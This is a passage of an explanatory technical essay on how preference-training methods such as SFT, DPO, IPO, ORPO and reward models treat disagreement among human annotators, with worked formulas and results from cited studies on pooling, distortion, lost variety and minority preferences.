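| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

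For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Another user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators simply liked different poems.

Some of the disagreements in the table are not about taste. A follow-up question would resolve an unclear request, and disagreement about errors may mean that some annotators missed a mistake. But the largest category is length, and much of the rest is also style, which is what a developer training for tone wants to change. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 on the two datasets). A difference in length between two responses does not show that the annotators have stable views about length.

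Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels don't express a preference. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up a preference on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more labels from them wouldn't cancel out their errors.

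The two papers are compatible, because someone could have a firm preference for short answers and no real view on how harmful a borderline answer is. But a developer can't assume that disagreement is mostly taste, or mostly noise, without checking whether people stand by their choices.

### A 70–30 split under each method

Suppose, as in the earlier RLHF example, that 70% of customers prefer A and that the reference model writes only A and B, equally often. SFT on the chosen responses then trains the model to write A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

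For DPO, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the best policy in terms of γ, the share of people who prefer A:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] × [γ / (1 − γ)]^(1/β)

The reference model's ratio is 1 here, so the odds are 7/3 to the power 1/β. As with RLHF, they are 7 to 3 at β = 1 but about 4,784 to 1 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would write A for this and two other splits.

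| Share who prefer A | SFT on chosen responses | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, customers would almost never see the formal reply that three in ten of them prefer.

Whether that is bad depends on why the 30 customers chose B. If they were careless, DPO with a small β corrects their mistakes, while SFT teaches the model to write the worse reply 30% of the time. If they really prefer formal replies, SFT preserves their taste and DPO nearly eliminates it. Raising β preserves the minority's choices equally well whether they come from taste or carelessness.

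These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Many people have judged this pair, or the model has learned the 70% from similar pairs. A model that memorised a single label for A would keep widening the gap without limit.
- The model can represent the best policy, and training continues until it gets there. Real training usually stops earlier, with a less extreme result.
- If there are more than two replies, preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise the formula can't hold for every pair at once.

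IPO is less extreme in this example. With τ = 0.1, it would stop at odds of about 7 to 1, so the model would write A 88% of the time.

ORPO has no comparable formula because it has no reference model, and so no starting ratio to multiply. Its best policy depends on λ, the length of the replies and where they differ, but it can still be calculated in simple cases. If A and B are single tokens and λ is 0.1, the best ORPO policy writes A about 68% of the time. If they are 100 tokens long and differ only in the first, it writes A about 64% of the time. At least in these cases, ORPO stays much closer than DPO to the split among customers.

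### What pooled comparisons lose

A pooled set of comparisons doesn't record how strongly people feel or which people hold which view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates both problems with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less.

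Pairwise comparisons can favour the answer that gives lower average satisfaction. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and rate an answer at 0.5 with the grant information and 0.6 without it. The other 20% rate it at 1 with the information and 0 without. Average satisfaction is 0.60 with the information and 0.48 without, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Scores from each customer would have shown how strongly they felt. If the data had included each customer's income, the chatbot could have learned to give the two groups different answers.

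Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a reward model trained on comparisons from a mixed group ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data on randomly selected pairs. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

In an earlier example, 60% of customers liked a joking reply best, the other 40% liked it least, and 90% of all customers preferred a serious reply to a curt one. The table shows how often the reply in each row wins.

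| Reply | Against joking | Against serious | Against curt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Serious | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| Curt | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

The serious reply gets the highest reward, although most customers prefer the joking one. Pooling can therefore favour a reply that few people dislike over the one that the majority prefers. But the joking reply would have won if the developer had left out the curt reply, which hardly anyone wants. In a related result, Chen, He and colleagues proved that with IPO, no fixed rule for sampling responses guarantees the highest probability to a reply that beats every alternative.

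Under the Borda count, people can also get the result they want by lying about their preferences. If everyone who liked the joking reply claimed to prefer the curt reply to the serious one, the serious reply's average would fall to 40% or less and the joking reply would win.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction pooling can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, users could end up half as satisfied as they might have been. They assume that each user's satisfaction u with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that

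P(the user prefers A to B) = σ(s × [u(A) − u(B)])

where s measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.)

Suppose s is 5. A fifth of users get a satisfaction of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. A wins 50.1% of comparisons, so the two replies look tied, but A's average satisfaction is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second's, but it moves each person's choices only about four times as far from an even split, because nobody can choose a reply more than 100% of the time.

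Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

if each user makes only one comparison. For s = 5 this is about 2.5, close to the ratio in the example. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a higher worst-case distortion. It can grow exponentially with s when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat, on average, in a direct comparison. Since these are worst cases, they don't show how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses.

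### Familiar answers and lost variety

Preference training can reduce variety even when nobody has a real preference between two responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this loss to annotators' liking for familiar text. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from an older version of HelpSteer. The response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher overall helpfulness rating.

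To measure this, they modelled the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective with this reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model writes them in the ratio 60:40. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the trained model writes the more familiar joke 92% of the time. In the 70–30 example, a majority preferred the winning reply, but here the less familiar joke drops from 40% to 8% because familiarity broke a tie.

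The estimated α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable one may be easier to follow, in which case part of the "bias" is a sensible preference for clarity. But the argument explains why a larger dataset might not restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes the point that such effects persist as the amount of preference data grows.

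That paper also found that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs could be less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could bring them closer in either case. This fits the theory that SFT copies the frequencies in its data, although Klypa and Cherednichenko's models became more repetitive when each prompt had one answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That may be harmless for factual questions, but it would matter more for jokes.

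Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. The models could evidently still write the less common answers, but the method doesn't determine which user should get which answer.

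### Treating disagreement as noise

Whether to keep labels from a minority of annotators depends on the target behaviour. A company that has defined its brand's voice can reasonably discard a label that contradicts its style guide. If it discards minority labels on jokes or moral questions, it may be discarding differences of opinion.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has one true preference, which annotators report with varying reliability. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability η during training. If the current model gives a probability of p to the preference that the annotator recorded, the estimated chance that the label is correct is

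w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

The loss gives the recorded label a weight of w and the opposite label a weight of 1 − w. If an annotator with an estimated reliability of 0.7 prefers a formal reply to a cheerful one, but the model assigns that preference a probability of only p = 0.1, then w is 0.21 and training gives most of the weight to the opposite label, which favours the cheerful reply.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, with labels from 227 annotators. It raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. When they deliberately corrupted labels in another test, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

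The method therefore works well against random errors, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements in MultiPref to causes such as style and unclear requests. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers can look unreliable under this method. The higher win rate doesn't show whether the method corrected mistakes or suppressed annotators' preferences, because AlpacaEval's LLM judge also favours some kinds of answers over others.

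A simpler option is to train on the pairs with the most agreement. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RA-DPO* for detecting sexism in social media posts, each labelled by six annotators. They used the majority label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Pairs or examples | F1 |
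|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.724 |
| SFT | 5,536 | 0.820 |
| DPO, all pairs | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| DPO, mostly high-agreement pairs | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| DPO, random pairs | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| DPO, only posts with a 3–3 split | 665 | 0.653 |

Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse, but selecting posts for agreement was no better than selecting them at random. Giving high-agreement pairs extra weight had no clear effect either (0.826). Minority views never counted as preferences in these runs, because the majority's label was always the chosen response. Filtering by agreement also removed many of the posts on which annotators disagreed.

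Annotator agreement was more useful after training, when it helped decide which posts the model shouldn't answer. When GPT-4o answered only the half of the posts with the highest reliability scores, it was 96.2% accurate. Those scores used the annotators' actual agreement, which a deployed system wouldn't have. With agreement predicted from the text, accuracy was 88.7%, barely above the 87.9% achieved using the model's confidence alone. Passing disputed posts to a person allows minority views to be considered. A chatbot could do something similar by asking which style the user wants, but the study tested only yes-or-no classification.

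### Ties and soft labels

Standard DPO has no label for a tie, so Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced its Bradley-Terry model with two existing models that allow ties. A tied pair then pushes the DPO margin towards zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two replies.

In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse. Modified versions of DPO could use the same pairs without this decline, and they kept the model closer to the reference model. But the near-ties didn't come from people who disagreed. For translation, they were pairs of outputs with nearly the same automatic quality score.

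If people split 70–30 over two replies, marking the pair as a tie would protect the minority's preferred reply if the reference model already writes both. It would also treat two replies that everyone finds equally good the same as two replies that some people strongly prefer over each other.

Soft labels keep more information because they record the 70–30 split, and SFT on them reproduces it. DPO with a soft label has the loss

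−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

where m is the margin in favour of A. This is the average loss over 70 labels for A and 30 for B, so the best policy at β = 0.1 still favours A by 4,784 to 1. A soft label stops the gap from growing without limit, as it could with a single label, but only a larger β or a different loss preserves the minority's share.

Cui and colleagues used soft labels to combine several classifiers for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Their loss includes a term that encourages or discourages disagreement among the classifiers, depending on its sign. The method cut cross-entropy against the annotators' votes by 40% to 78% compared with other approaches. They chose the sign that best predicted the annotators' votes on validation data, but if those votes contain careless errors, accurate predictions will reproduce them.

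### Predicting when people will disagree

An ordinary reward model gives a divisive joke and a bland one the same score if they do equally well on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models had no labels showing which criterion an annotator had used, but they predicted a much wider spread of scores when trained on the combined data.

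The researchers then ranked responses by the low end of the predicted range. On prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best of the new models. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the low end protects people who strongly object to a response, but not people with unusual tastes, because a joke that a third of users love and the rest dislike would also score badly.

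Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a similar approach to find pairs that divide people. They measured the chance that a model rates a divisive pair as more divisive than a pair people agree on, where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. The best models that predicted a range did better but were still far from reliable, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

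LLM judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree about which answer is better. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. Much of the evidence on DPO and ORPO comes from such judges, so a higher win rate may partly mean that a model has learned to favour one side of a disagreement.

### Separate answers for different people

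If half of users want only cheerful replies and the other half want only formal ones, no single policy can satisfy more than half of them on average. A policy that adapts its replies to each user's group can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for learning such a policy from one comparison per user. Users can belong to several groups at once, and the method guarantees a limit on distortion within each group.

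The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, which were used to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-off group, its distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback with one policy for everyone. The improvement was small, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing replies.

This approach protects minorities without treating their labels as errors, as long as the developer has identified the right groups and knows who belongs to them. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the guarantee is no better than for a single policy. People in the same group can also disagree, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

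A developer can avoid groups by training on each person's own data. DITTO did this with four emails per person, so other people's preferences could not override the user's. That suits a personal writing assistant, but a company's support assistant usually has very little data on a new customer.
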